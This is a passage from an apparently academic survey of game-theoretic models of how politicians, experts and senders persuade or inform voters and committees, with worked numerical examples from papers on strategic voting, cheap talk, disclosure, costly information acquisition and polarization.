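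Strategic voters also have little reason to vote against their messages. In the illustration, a voter with message a has about one chance in 12 million of deciding the election. If the right policy is worth $1,000 to her, voting against her message is worth less than a hundredth of a cent. A voter who gets even a little satisfaction from voting for the policy she believes is better would do that instead. Heese and Lauermann cite evidence that shareholders vote strategically, although laboratory tests of whether people reason about ties have given mixed results.

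### The truthful equilibrium

The theorem establishes only that the sender gets what he wants in some equilibrium. Heese and Lauermann also prove that, under the same messages, there is another equilibrium in which the full-information outcome wins with probability approaching one. When voters all want the same thing, such an equilibrium exists whatever messages the sender uses. Voters could ignore the messages and still almost always choose correctly. The strategy that is best for the group does at least as well, and it is an equilibrium.

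In the truthful equilibrium, voters cannot simply trust their messages. In the illustration, if every nonpartisan with message a voted for A, A's share in the true case would be 80 percent. The race would then be as lopsided as when the share is 20 percent, and a tie would again suggest that the message was false. Some voters with message a must therefore vote for B to keep the race closer. With 101 voters, A's equilibrium share in the true case in α is about 73 percent. A voter with message a who supposes a tie then gives α a probability of about 86 percent. If A's share were 76 percent, she would give α only about 12 percent, and most voters like her would switch to B. As the electorate grows, A's share in this equilibrium falls towards 60 percent, which is as far from one half as its share in the empty case.

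Heese and Lauermann use this difference to argue that voters could plausibly end up in the manipulated equilibrium. A voter there only has to work out what her message would mean if it came from the empty case, and vote accordingly. Small changes in others' behaviour do not affect her choice, but they would in the truthful equilibrium. Even a voter who expects everyone else to vote sincerely will vote against her message, because sincere voting also makes the election lopsided in the true case.

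They also point out that the full-information outcome is not always best for voters, since a majority may gain a little while a minority loses a lot. This reply is weak in their basic model, because all nonpartisans there agree on the right policy in each state. If the prior is even and the sender reverses the outcome, partisans on each side still get their policy about half the time, but everyone else almost always gets the wrong one, so voters who could coordinate would choose the truthful equilibrium.

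The evidence on which equilibrium voters would reach is also weaker than early drafts suggested. The 2019 draft studied a sender who is the voters' only source of information. It proved that if voters start from almost any pattern of behaviour and twice adjust to what the others are doing, a large electorate comes very close to the manipulated equilibrium. A 2021 draft by Heese and Lauermann called that equilibrium "attracting" for this reason.

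The result does not extend to voters who have their own signals, according to a footnote in the 2019 draft. Voters with message z keep overreacting to one another, so their behaviour jumps back and forth without settling. When the race is slightly closer in one state, they infer that a tie would almost certainly mean that state. Nearly all of them then switch at once, and the next adjustment is just as extreme. The published article claims only that voters with message a or b would keep voting as they do if the others' behaviour changed slightly. Nobody has shown that an electorate with its own information would reach the manipulated equilibrium from an arbitrary starting point.

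### Voters who compare messages

The sender also depends on voters not knowing what messages the others received. If every voter could see all the messages, the messages together would almost always reveal the state, and the full-information outcome would win. *Targeted Advertising in Elections* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where a challenger sends different advertisements to left-wing and right-wing voters. If the two groups saw each other's advertisements, targeting would do no better than public disclosure.

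Much less openness can be enough. In the illustration with 101 voters, suppose one voter with message a compares it with the messages of a few others chosen at random, while everyone else votes as before. In the true case, all of them have message a, while in the empty case each has it with probability 1 in 2,500. One matching message cuts the odds that hers is false from 5,200 to one to about two to one. Two matching messages make the odds more than a thousand to one that hers is true, even if the vote is tied, so she should vote for A.

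Larger electorates are harder to protect in this way, because the evidence from a tie grows faster with the size of the electorate than the evidence from a conversation does. With the same vote shares, a voter would need about 15 matching messages in an electorate of 1,001 and nearly 120 in one of 10,001. Few people talk politics with that many others, but a newspaper could easily collect that many messages by asking its readers what they had been told.

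Heese and Lauermann reply that people with different preferences may not tell each other the truth. A voter who wants to influence others will consider when her report would change their votes, just as she considers when her own vote would matter. The sender's messages still affect this reasoning, so conversation among voters makes his task harder but does not necessarily defeat it. The reply is plausible when voters' interests conflict, but it is weaker in the basic model, where nonpartisans differ only in how much evidence they need. Heese and Lauermann do not model conversation, so how much of it the scheme can withstand is unknown.

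### When voting is costly

In the basic model, everyone has to vote. If voting takes time or money, the sender must also get the right people to turn out, and his scheme seems to make this harder. Voters with message a or b think they are probably in the true case, where the result is lopsided and their votes hardly matter, so they have less reason to vote than those with message z. If many of them stay at home, fewer people vote in the true case, so ties there become more likely and a tie is weaker evidence of the empty case.

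In *Persuasion in Elections when Voting is Costly*, Heese and Lauermann (2024) study this problem in a model where the size of the electorate is random and each voter draws her own cost of voting. They prove that the same three messages can still reverse the outcome with probability arbitrarily close to one under either of two conditions. One is that voters' own signals are imprecise enough, where the imprecision required depends on how certain the sender wants to be of success.

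The other condition is that few voters are partisans or nearly so. The precision of voters' signals then does not matter, because the swing voter's curse helps the sender. In the empty case, the few voters with message a or b nearly all vote for the right policy. Voters with z can only add noise, so most of them abstain. Turnout is therefore much lower than in the true case, where everyone has message a or b. When nearly everyone who votes agrees, one more vote matters only if almost nobody else has voted, which is far more likely in the empty case. So a voter who supposes that her vote is decisive concludes that she is in the empty case and votes against her message, as before. The written proof covers a version with symmetric states and policies, though Heese and Lauermann say that the general case follows in the same way.

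They have no general result for an electorate with many partisans and precise signals, and they conjecture that persuasion may be limited there. They expect, but have not proved, that some message rule can always upset the full-information outcome at least partly. Their messages are also designed for elections where everyone votes, so a sender might do better with messages that encouraged the right voters to turn out.

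### Voters with opposed interests

The theorem also assumes that all nonpartisans want the same policy once they know the state. If some voters are contrarians, who want A in β and B in α, the scheme still works as long as the election would be closer without the sender than it would be if everyone knew the state. This condition always holds in the basic model but can fail when groups have opposed interests.

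Suppose 70 percent of voters support an incumbent when they are unsure where the challenger stands, but the winner would get only 52 percent if they knew. The race is then closer when the messages are true than when they are empty. A tie therefore makes voters more confident that their messages are true, so they have no reason to take them to mean the opposite of what they say. Heese and Lauermann leave open whether a different set of messages could still give the sender any outcome he wants in such an electorate.

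## Politicians who already know the truth and cannot commit

Most senders discussed so far choose a test, or a rule for sending messages, before they know what it will show. A politician often knows the facts already, and nothing forces him to report them honestly. He can make claims that nobody can check, which economists call cheap talk. He can prove some facts and keep quiet about others. Or he can promise a policy, and voters can treat the promise as a clue to what he knows.

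Some economists expect competition to make politicians share what they know. In an influential version of this argument, Donald Wittman wrote in 1989 that an informed politician can win office by informing the voters (quoted in Kartik, Squintani and Tinn, *Information Revelation in Constant-Sum Games*, 2026). Each model below drops a premise of that argument.

### Claims that nobody can check

Wittman's politician needs voters to believe him. With the single voter who thinks state α is 30 percent likely, a sender who can commit to a test wins 60 percent of the time, but one who can only talk never wins. The general reason, given by Little (2023) in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, is that if some message made the voter more favourable, the sender would use it in every state, so it would carry no information.

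Talk can still sway a group. In Alonso and Câmara's opening example, a proposal needs two votes, each of three voters gains from it in only one of three equally likely states, and a test that rules out one of the two false states always gets the proposal passed. A politician who knows the state can do the same by naming one of the two false states at random. Whichever state he names, the two voters whose states remain possible approve, so the proposal always passes and he gains nothing by lying. Each voter expects to lose 0.3, as with the test.

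The politician does not need commitment here because he wins whichever message he sends. In Alonso and Câmara's reform example, by contrast, one test result leads everyone to reject the reform, and a politician free to lie would never report it.

The example is fragile in other ways. If the politician even slightly preferred the support of one particular pair of voters, he would always rule out the third voter's state, and nobody would believe him. There is also an equilibrium in which the voters ignore him and reject the proposal.

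In *Expert advice to a voting body* (2015), Keith Schnakenberg traced the problem to the voting rule. Under some rules, a group can prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Majority rule produces this cycle when three voters rank the options xyz, yzx and zxy. Schnakenberg found that every rule that allows such cycles also allows an expert to manipulate voters in ways that lower their welfare. Unanimity protects the voters in the example from both talk and the politician's test.

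*The downsides of information transmission and voting* (Schnakenberg, 2017) compares three remedies: competition between experts, voting on one dimension of a proposal at a time, and letting the expert say only whether he endorses the proposal. None removes the harm entirely, but restricting the expert to endorsements avoids the worst manipulation and preserves useful advice.

The example shows why that limit helps. Suppose the politician can only say "yes" or "no". If one of these words led to rejection, he would never use it, so the other would carry no information and the proposal would fail. If both led to approval, at least one voter would belong to both winning pairs. She would have to think her own state at least 48 percent likely after either word, which is impossible because her beliefs must average to the 33 percent she started with.

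Jeong (2019) found in *Using Cheap Talk to Polarize or Unify a Group of Decision Makers* that cheap talk can also lead voters to ignore their private information and vote as an expert wishes, even though they know the expert is biased.

Talk is more useful when it concerns what candidates want. In *Directional cheap talk in electoral campaigns*, Schnakenberg found that candidates can credibly reveal in which direction from the centre their preferences lie. According to Schnakenberg's *Communication in Collective Choice Environments* (2014), voters still cannot tell which candidate is more extreme. This makes sense if neither direction is more popular, because candidates then have no reason to lie about their direction, but all would like to seem moderate.

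### Provable facts and what silence reveals

A politician who can prove that the state is α does better than one who can only talk. In the single-voter example, he wins whenever the state is α, which is 30 percent of the time. When the state is β, he has no proof to offer, and the voter concludes from his silence that the state is β.

Voters can learn just as much from silence when there are many possible facts. Suppose a policy's quality is a whole number from 1 to 10, each equally likely, and the politician wants voters to think it as high as possible. If he never disclosed it, they would expect 5.5, so he would rather prove any quality of 6 or more. Silence would then mean 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so he would also prove a 4 or a 5. Repeating the argument leaves only a quality of 1 undisclosed. As Little notes, people therefore reveal mediocre news when silence would look worse.

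The argument fails if voters are unsure whether the politician has any evidence. Suppose he has none half the time. When he does have evidence, he hides a quality of 4 or less, because voters expect a quality of about 4.6 when he is silent. A politician without evidence cannot prove that he has none, so voters judge him the same way as one who is hiding a low quality.

It also fails if he only needs the voter to approve. Suppose she approves the policy if she expects a quality of at least 6. The politician can say that the quality is at least 2 whenever that is true. The average of 2 to 10 is 6, so she approves. A politician whose policy has a quality of 10 has no reason to say more, because he already has her vote. The politician therefore wins 90 percent of the time, as often as with the best test he could have designed in advance.

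Maria Titova and Kun Zhang generalise this in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025). If the sender's best outcome under commitment involves no randomness within any state, he can also reach it with provable statements, provided he does at least as well in every state as he would if the receiver knew the truth. The result does not cover the single-voter example with two states, because the best test there favours A only some of the time in β.

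The voter could instead assume the worst that each statement allows, and take "at least 2" to mean exactly 2. The politician would then have to prove a quality of 6 or more to win, and would win half the time. Both this skeptical pattern and the trusting one are equilibria.

### Disclosure and the voting rule

The number of votes a proposal needs affects how much evidence experts disclose. In *Deliberation, disclosure of information, and voting*, Jackson and Tan (2013) studied voters who consult experts who may conceal their signals but cannot lie. Unanimity can produce more disclosure and higher total utility than majority rule, but the rule that produces the most disclosure is not always best for voters.

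Suppose three voters will choose A if they believe the probability of α is at least 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7 respectively, and α is 60 percent likely. An expert who always wants A has conclusive evidence about α half the time. He shows it when it favours A and otherwise stays silent. After silence, the probability of α is 0.3/0.7, or 43 percent, which is enough for two of the voters. Under majority rule, A therefore always wins, and the expert never reveals evidence against it.

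If A needs all three votes, the expert must show good evidence to win. The right policy then wins 70 percent of the time instead of 60, and the voters' total expected gain, in the payoffs of the common model, rises from 0.40 to 0.48. But if the first two voters' thresholds were 0.1 and 0.2, the expert would show the same extra evidence under unanimity and the total would fall from 0.80 to 0.60, because those two voters would want A even if the expert stayed silent.

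Jackson and Tan also found that disclosure comes close to complete in a large enough society.

### Different facts for different voters

In *Targeted Advertising in Elections*, Titova gives an example of a challenger who tells each group of voters a different truth. His policy is equally likely to fall anywhere from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right), and the status quo is 0. Left-wing voters' ideal policy is −0.2 and right-wing voters' is 0.4, and their losses grow with the square of the distance from their ideal. The challenger needs both groups' votes to win.

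Left-wing voters prefer him if his policy lies between −0.4 and 0, and right-wing voters if it lies between 0 and 0.8. No policy other than the status quo suits both groups, and no shared belief makes both approve, so he never wins with public advertising. Suppose instead that he privately tells left-wing voters whether his policy lies between −0.4 and 0.2, and right-wing voters whether it lies between −0.4 and 0.8. Each group is just willing to approve when its answer is yes. He wins when both answers are yes, which happens 30 percent of the time. Everything he says is true, but whenever he wins, one of the groups would have preferred the status quo.

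Silence reveals the politician's policy only when he loses. When he wins, he already has both groups' votes and gains nothing by being more exact. If his policy is 0.5, any true statement he makes to left-wing voters must be consistent with 0.5, and sceptical voters will assume his policy is at or near 0.5.

Polarisation helps him. If right-wing voters wanted 0.5 instead of 0.4, his chance of winning would rise to 34 percent, because they would dislike the status quo more and accept a wider range of alternatives.

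Titova assumes that people vote to express a view, whether or not their votes affect the outcome. Strategic voters would be harder to fool. A right-wing voter who supposed that her vote was decisive would realise that the left-wing group had also approved, and therefore that the policy must lie between −0.4 and 0.2. That is worse for her than the status quo, so she would reject it.

The example also lacks a rival who can answer the advertisements. Titova cites earlier work in which two candidates in symmetric positions both advertise, and their advertisements reveal all the information, whether they are public or private. If one candidate hides a fact to win votes, the other would gain by proving it. Wittman's argument is strongest here, but it requires the rival to know the fact and be able to prove it to the voters who would care.

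### Platforms as clues

Candidates often cannot prove what they know and instead offer policies. In the model of Kartik and colleagues, two candidates who care only about winning each have private evidence about which policy is best. They announce platforms at the same time, and a voter infers what she can about the best policy from both platforms before choosing a candidate. The winner carries out his platform.

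Suppose the best policy is a number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each candidate's signal equals that number plus an independent normal error, also with mean 0 and variance 1. A candidate's best estimate is then half his signal. If the signals are 2 and 1 and both candidates are honest, they propose 1 and 0.5. The voter infers both signals and estimates the best policy at (2 + 1)/3 = 1, because two signals justify moving further from 0 than one does. She therefore elects the candidate who proposed 1, the more extreme policy. This gives each candidate a reason to exaggerate, so honesty is not an equilibrium.

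In one equilibrium, each candidate proposes two thirds of their own signal. The platforms are then 1.33 and 0.67, and the voter is indifferent because her estimate of 1 is halfway between them. Kartik and colleagues call this anti-pandering. Pandering would mean moving platforms towards what voters already believe, which is 0 here.

The voter's indifference extends beyond this example because the game is constant-sum, meaning that one candidate's chance of winning always falls by as much as the other's rises. Suppose each candidate wins half the time overall.

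1. Whatever rule the voter follows, a candidate's chance of winning depends only on the two platforms. His signal matters to him only because it helps him predict his rival's platform.
2. Candidate A can guarantee himself at least one half by ignoring his signal and drawing a platform at random, in the proportions he normally uses. If some platform of B's beat that mixture, B would always propose it. So A wins at least half the time after every signal, and since his average is one half, he wins exactly half the time after each.
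3. After any signal, no platform can give A more than one half, or he would choose it. The random mixture gives him at least one half, so every platform he ever uses must give him exactly one half, whatever his signal.
4. Now suppose that B has a high or a low signal and proposes a different platform after each. A thinks B's signal is high with probability 0.7 if his own is high, and 0.3 if it is low. Let one of A's platforms win with probability p against B's high platform and q against his low one. Step 3 requires 0.7p + 0.3q = 0.5 and 0.3p + 0.7q = 0.5, so p and q are both 0.5.

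All of a candidate's platforms therefore win equally often against any given platform the rival uses. More generally, either one candidate always wins, or each wins with a fixed probability whatever the two propose. The voter randomizes only if she is indifferent, so in both cases she does no better than if she always elected the same candidate. At best, that candidate's platform uses all the information in his own signal and none of the information in his rival's.

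Wittman's premise that politicians benefit from informing voters fails here, because no platform wins more votes than another. The table shows the voter's resulting loss in the example.

| What the candidates do | Average squared error of the policy | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Both ignore their signals and propose 0 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Both exaggerate | 0.56 | Yes |
| One is honest and always wins | 0.50 | Yes, the best one |
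| Both are honest, and the more extreme one wins | 0.41 | No |
| Both propose 44 percent of their signals, and the more extreme one wins | 0.40 | No |
| The policy reflects both signals fully | 0.33 | No |

Some pandering would help the voter. She elects the candidate with the more extreme signal, and extreme signals tend to contain larger errors, so she would prefer him to moderate his position a little, but candidates lose votes when they do this.

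The argument works only if the candidates' signals are related. If A's signal told him nothing about B's, step 4 would fix only the average of p and q, and Kartik and colleagues give an example in which the voter then gets the best policy every time. The candidates must also choose their platforms at the same time. If A proposes first, B can learn A's signal from the platform and offer the best policy given both signals, and the voter can always elect B. A is then sure to lose and has no reason to mislead anyone. The limit barely changes if candidates care a little about policy, but candidates who care a lot about it and largely agree with the voter can bring in more information.

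### When voters know more than the candidates

In Kartik and colleagues' model, the voter knows only the prior and the platforms. A large electorate with its own evidence can choose the better of two platforms, but it is limited to what the candidates offer.

*Wisdom of the Crowd?* (Prato and Wolton 2017) studies candidates who want the right policy as well as office. Everyone wants policy A in state α and policy B in state β, which has probability b below one half. Some voters know the state, and each candidate knows it with probability π. If the platforms differ, the informed voters elect the right one in a large electorate. If the platforms match, the winner is random. An informed politician like Wittman's would cause no problem here, but candidates who don't know the state do, because voters then need one of them to offer A and the other B.

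Suppose b is 0.4 and π is 0.5. An uninformed candidate who offers B can win only if the state is β. He then wins for certain if his rival is uninformed, and half the time if his rival is informed and offers B too. His chance is 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.25) = 30 percent. If he switches to A, he wins half the time when his rival also offers A and loses otherwise, so his chance is 40 percent. The switch raises his chance by 10 percentage points, or 1/2 − b in general. But it means that neither candidate offers the right policy when the state is β and the rival is uninformed, which happens with probability b(1−π), or 20 percent here.

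If he puts weight ω on holding office and 1−ω on getting the policy right, he is willing to offer B only if

(1/2 − b)ω < b(1−π)(1−ω).

Here that means ω is below two thirds. Prato and Wolton prove that the election can aggregate information if and only if this condition holds, and it never holds for candidates who care only about winning. When it fails, uninformed candidates both offer A, so the wrong policy wins whenever the state is β and neither candidate knows it, however many voters do. In the example, this happens 10 percent of the time.

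Better-informed candidates make the condition harder to meet, because each expects the other to offer B when it is needed. If π is 0.9, ω must be below 29 percent. But when the condition fails, the error falls to 0.4 percent, so voters lose little from the failure.

Letting more people run does not reliably solve the problem. If any citizen can run at a cost, each hopes that someone else will, and in symmetric equilibria the probability that anyone runs falls as the electorate grows. A third candidate solves the problem if the entry cost is very low. At intermediate costs, the possibility of a third candidate can make matters worse, because the first two rely on the newcomer to offer B.

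McMurray (2025), in *Candidate Opinions versus Voter Opinions*, drops Wittman's premise that politicians know something the electorate does not. The candidates want what voters want, each has her own signal, and the policy can lie anywhere on a line. A candidate's platform matters only if she wins. If she stands to the right of her rival and wins, the voters' pooled evidence must favour the right, and in a large electorate that evidence is almost always correct. So she chooses the policy that would be best given that she wins, and may stay on the right even when her own signal points far to the left.

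For example, suppose the best policy is equally likely to lie anywhere from −1 to 1, and the candidates have no useful evidence. They would stand at −0.5 and 0.5, the average best policy on each side of 0, and a large electorate would elect the one closer to the best policy. The average squared error would be 0.08, compared with 0.33 if both stood at 0. Polarisation helps voters here because it gives them a choice between different policies.

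McMurray finds that polarisation is the most robust equilibrium, though others exist, including one in which one candidate overreacts to her signal and the other underreacts. The model is hard to solve, and the numerical results cover only cases with few possible signals. A candidate is sensible to ignore her own evidence only if voters' errors are independent. If many voters had relied on the same misleading source, a candidate who deferred to them would discard evidence that the electorate needed.

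## Voters who can be persuaded and can also investigate

In most of the models above, voters either gather their own information or face a politician trying to persuade them, but not both. In practice, a voter who reads a campaign's report can also investigate further. Whether she does depends partly on how much doubt the report leaves, so the politician has to take this into account when he designs it.

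### One voter who can check

The voter in the earlier example thinks state α is 30 percent likely and votes for A if she thinks α is at least as likely as β. If she cannot investigate, a politician who commits to a test in advance can win her vote 60 percent of the time. *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition* (Matysková and Montes 2021) lets her gather any further evidence she likes after seeing the result. In the paper's main case, this costs her λ per unit of uncertainty removed, measured by entropy, as it does for the voters in Gomberg and Hoshino's model of polls. If the right choice is worth 1 to her, going from even odds to certainty costs 0.69λ.

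Suppose λ is 1 and the politician uses the test that would win 60 percent of the time if the voter did not investigate. A favourable result leaves her at even odds, where more evidence is most valuable. She investigates until she thinks α is either 73 or 27 percent likely, and the two outcomes are equally probable. A therefore wins only 30 percent of the time.

The politician can do better by giving her that evidence himself. He loses nothing, her votes stay the same, and she has no reason to look further. When her own research stops at 27 percent, she votes for B, although α is sometimes true. Once he controls all the evidence, he can produce the favourable result in those α cases too, with α exactly 73 percent likely after that result. It then occurs 0.3/0.73 = 41 percent of the time.

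Matysková and Montes prove that there is always an equilibrium in which the politician reveals enough that the voter never investigates. The next table shows the results of their formula for several costs.

| Cost λ | Belief in α at which she votes for A without checking | A wins | Voter is right | Voter would be right without the politician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She cannot investigate | 50% | 60% | 70% | 70% |
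| 2 | 62% | 48% | 82% | 70% |
| 1 | 73% | 41% | 89% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 34% | 96% | 88% |

With λ at 2, the voter would not investigate on her own, because at 30 percent she is already fairly sure of B. But she would investigate at even odds, so weak evidence from the politician can prompt her to learn more. Because he does not want her to check, he has to provide evidence strong enough that she doesn't investigate.

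### When cheaper enquiry hurts

Making it easier for a voter to investigate never helps the politician. Matysková and Montes show that it never hurts the voter either when there are two states of the world and two choices, as long as the politician gains something from persuasion. With more choices, it can hurt the voter.

In their example, an adviser and a decision-maker agree on the direction of a change but not on its size. Suppose the decision-maker is a minister who can move a tax rate by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 steps, and a rise and a cut are equally likely to be right. The adviser wants one step in the right direction and the minister wants two. Each loses the square of the distance between the actual change and their own ideal.

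If the minister cannot investigate, the adviser makes her 87.5 percent sure of the direction, since any more certainty would lead her to take two steps. She takes one step and expects to lose 2.00. If she can investigate at λ = 15, she would do so when 87.5 percent sure, so the adviser leaves her only 84 percent sure, and her expected loss rises to 2.25. As λ falls towards 6, her certainty drops to 79 percent and her expected loss rises to about 2.67. Below 6, no message can keep her from investigating and then taking two steps, so the adviser reveals everything and her loss falls to zero.

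Limiting a voter to a rigid form of enquiry can cause trouble even when she has only two choices. Matysková and Montes point to work by Bizzotto, Rüdiger and Vigier (2020), in which the decision-maker can buy only one signal, with a fixed quality and price. Suppose the original voter can buy a signal that costs 0.2 and is right 90 percent of the time. She votes for A without buying it once she is 70 percent sure of α. The politician's best test either makes her 70 percent sure of α or reveals β, so she never buys the signal, and she votes correctly 87 percent of the time.

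If the price falls to 0.1, the politician instead leaves the voter either 80 or 20 percent sure that the state is α. At 20 percent she is just willing to buy the signal, and the politician profits because it wrongly favours A one time in ten when the state is β. The voter's payoff after the fee falls from 0.87 to 0.80. This cannot happen in the first example, where the voter can choose any evidence and the politician cannot exploit the flaws of a particular signal.

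### Committees whose members have their own evidence

Ghosh, Postl and Roy (2017), in *Optimal size of majoritarian committees under persuasion*, found that a majority committee facing a biased expert never gains from having more than five members. The committee members all want the same thing, and each has a free private signal. The expert always wants them to choose A and commits to a public message about the state. In this draft, they leave paid signals for later work.

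Suppose A is the right choice in state α, which has probability 0.3, and each member's signal is right 80 percent of the time. The expert can get every member to vote for A, whatever their signal, by sending a message that raises the probability of α to 80 percent. A member whose own signal points to β then considers the two states equally likely and votes for A. The expert can send this message 0.3/0.8 = 37.5 percent of the time, and the other message reveals β.

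Alternatively, he can reveal α for certain in some cases and let the members vote on their signals in the others, hoping that they mistakenly choose A. A single member makes enough mistakes for this to work, and A wins 40.5 percent of the time. Three members make fewer mistakes, and A would win only 35.5 percent of the time, so the expert overpowers their signals instead. With three or more members, nobody's signal affects the vote, and adding members changes nothing.

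| Members | Right without the expert | Right with the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 92.5% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 92.5% |
| 101 | Almost 100% | 92.5% |

For some other priors and signals, three members still make enough mistakes that the expert prefers to leave them alone, and it takes five to make the expert switch, which is always enough. If A is more likely than not to be right, one member does as well as any larger number. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that a large firm should let all its shareholders vote and keep outside experts away, while a smaller firm should appoint a small committee and invite outside experts.

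The limit of five depends on Ghosh and colleagues' restriction to equilibria in which members with the same signal all vote the same way, without randomizing. After a message that makes α slightly more than 80 percent likely, five members who followed their signals would be right about 94 percent of the time. Following their signals is not an equilibrium, because a member with a β signal who assumes the others are tied slightly prefers A. But because members have the same interests, there is an equilibrium at least as accurate in which those with β signals occasionally vote for A. Votes then still depend on signals after the expert's message, and a large committee is almost always right, as Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theorem implies.

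It also matters that the members' signals are free. Members ignore their signals after hearing the expert's message, but the expert provides better evidence because they have them. Without signals, the committee would vote for A 60 percent of the time and be right only 70 percent of the time, instead of 92.5 percent. If members had to buy signals before hearing the expert, they would have no reason to buy signals they expected to ignore, and the expert would no longer have to provide better evidence. If they could buy signals afterwards, the threat of checking would remain, but each member would be tempted to leave the checking to the others.

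*Consensus Building* (Caillaud and Tirole 2007) comes closer to a model of a committee whose members choose whether to learn. A project's sponsor has hard evidence, but members must spend effort to understand it. The sponsor can rely on a persuasion cascade, in which one member who has studied the evidence sways the others. Suppose a second member thinks the project has a 40 percent chance of benefiting her, and that if it benefits the first member it has a 70 percent chance of benefiting her too. The first member's endorsement is then enough to persuade her, and she doesn't study the evidence herself. Here the sponsor wants one member to investigate and chooses that member strategically. Caillaud and Tirole find that he gains when members' interests are more alike.

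### A large electorate

A single voter who decides the outcome has good reason to check a politician's claims. In a large electorate, each ballot hardly matters, so an individual voter's threat to check is barely credible. The politician is instead constrained by how much voters learn collectively, and Heese shows that this can settle at a high or a low level even when all voters want the same thing. His model has no politician, so the following example is an inference from his theorem, not a result he states.

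Suppose 1,001 voters all want A to win in state α and B to win in state β, both mistakes are equally bad, and α is 30 percent likely. A signal that is right with probability 1/2 + x costs a voter x³. Before voters decide how much to learn, a politician publishes the result of a test. A favourable result raises the probability of α to 51 percent and occurs 0.3/0.51 = 59 percent of the time. An unfavourable result reveals that the state is β, and B wins.

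After a result favourable to A, voters enter the election with A slightly favoured. In the high-information equilibrium, their signals are right about 53 percent of the time, and the right policy wins about 98 percent of the time in either state. Overall, A wins about 30 percent of the time, which is how often it is the better policy. In the low-information equilibrium, about 17 percent of voters back A without learning, and the others' signals are right only about 50.007 percent of the time. A gets about 58 percent of the vote in both states and always wins, so its overall chance of winning is 59 percent, nearly the same as if voters could not investigate at all.

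Without the test, A would win about 30 percent of the time in the high-information equilibrium and almost never in the low-information one, where voters would follow their initial preference for B. So the politician gains nothing where voters learn a lot, but where they learn little he gains almost as much as a public test can give him. This gain does not depend on voters staying at the low-information equilibrium, which is fragile. If their learning fell to zero, everyone would vote for A after a favourable result, and A would win just as often.

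A lone voter with the same costs would be much harder to persuade. She could become certain at a cost of 0.125, so she would check unless she was already 87.5 percent sure, and A's chance of winning would be at most 34 percent. The large electorate can be far better informed than she is at almost no cost per voter, but only if voters expect one another to learn. The politician has no reason to reveal more to a well-informed electorate, because it elects A about 30 percent of the time whatever public test he designs. He does have a reason to reveal more to a single voter, because better evidence can stop her from checking.

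The test must also push voters slightly past even odds. If it left them exactly indifferent, the low-information equilibrium would disappear, and the politician would depend on nobody investigating.

### What voters learn and what parties offer

Politicians can also respond to voters' attention by changing their policies. Voters may then choose the better of two platforms even though neither is what an informed majority would have wanted.

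In *Electoral Competition with Rationally Inattentive Voters* (Matějka and Tabellini, 2017), two candidates choose platforms to win an election. Voters know roughly what platforms to expect, but noticing a departure takes attention. Those with the most to lose from a small change watch most closely, so candidates give their interests more weight.

For example, suppose three quarters of voters want a policy of 0 and one quarter want 4, and each voter's loss grows with the square of the policy's distance from her ideal. If everyone paid full attention, candidates in this model would offer the average, 1. Each minority voter would then be three times as far from her ideal as each majority voter, so she pays closer attention. If attention rose in proportion to distance, the policy would settle at about 1.5. The majority would choose 0 in a straight vote, but it loses ground here because the policy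 is closer to its ideal and it therefore pays less attention.

The same logic applies across issues. People pay little attention to public goods that everyone wants, because they expect candidates to provide roughly the right amount. They watch targeted benefits closely, because recipients always want more of them and other people oppose them. Matějka and Tabellini show that candidates then provide too few public goods and too many targeted benefits, and that the problem grows when voters can get more detailed information about single issues. They also find a self-reinforcing pattern like Heese's, in which programmes that relieve poverty give poor people more time for politics and so lead candidates to offer more such programmes.

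Vaeth (2025), in *Rational Voter Learning, Issue Alignment, and Polarization*, studies voters who are unsure which policies are best for them on several issues. A voter choosing between two parties needs to know only which one is closer to her, so she learns only where she stands along the line between the parties' positions. For example, if one party is more left-wing on the economy and more liberal on social questions, she finds out whether she leans towards that combination or its opposite.

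Suppose voters' true positions along this line are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If each voter learns only which side of the centre she is on, her best estimate of her position is 0.8 from the centre on that side. A voter at 0.1 estimates that she is at 0.8, and an electorate with most people near the centre appears to have two camps, even though nobody in the model is biased or influenced by other people.

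When voters learn before parties choose their platforms, making information easier to get moves platforms further from the policy that is best for voters, even though voters know more. Better-informed voters are further apart in their views and respond less to small changes in platforms, so parties can move towards the policies they prefer themselves. Platforms that are further apart raise the stakes of the election, which gives voters more reason to learn.

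Some changes in voters' interests also have no effect. If events shifted everyone's interests toward a more right-wing economy and, by the same amount, toward more liberal social policies, neither party in the example would become closer to any voter. Voters would not learn about the change, and the parties would not respond to it, even though an informed majority would want them to.

When parties choose their platforms before voters investigate, they can influence what voters learn. One party may moderate to tilt voters' learning in its favour, while its more extreme rival may move further from the centre, even past its own ideal policy, to give voters more reason to investigate. Vaeth finds that making information easier to get increases polarization in this case too, because it weakens the motive to moderate.

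Personalized news can have a better effect. *Electoral Accountability and Selection with Personalized Information Aggregation* (Li and Hu 2020) considers an incumbent whose record may be good or bad. Left-wing, centrist and right-wing groups of voters each choose the summary of the record that is most useful to them, within a limit on their attention. News is useful to a committed supporter only if it sometimes changes her vote. Suppose a good record is as likely as a bad one, and she would abandon her party only if she thought a bad record at least 75 percent likely. She then needs strong evidence to switch, and with limited attention she can get it only rarely, so her news usually favours her own party.

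This bias makes extreme voters poor judges of the incumbent, but when they disagree, the centrists decide the election. Suppose any two groups form a majority, and the centrists' news is right 99 percent of the time. The right-wing group supports the incumbent 70 percent of the time after a good record and 60 percent after a bad one, and the left-wing group 40 and 30 percent. If the three groups' news is independent, the incumbent wins 81 percent of the time with a good record and 19 percent with a bad one. If the two extreme groups instead ignored the record and always voted for their own parties, the figures would be 99 and 1 percent.

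Li and Hu therefore find that greater polarization or shorter attention can improve or weaken voters' control over politicians. In the example it improves control because the centrists are well informed, but it would weaken control if they knew little. Li and Hu's voters back the candidate they prefer however likely a tie is, so their incentive to learn does not shrink as the electorate grows. In a large electorate like those Martinelli studied, the centrists would have little reason to become so well informed.

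In *The Politics of Personalized News Aggregation* (2019), a monopolist chooses voters' news to maximize their attention. As Vaeth notes, the candidates then offer different policies even though they care only about winning. The monopolist is a kind of sender, but it does not care who wins.

### Questions no model has answered

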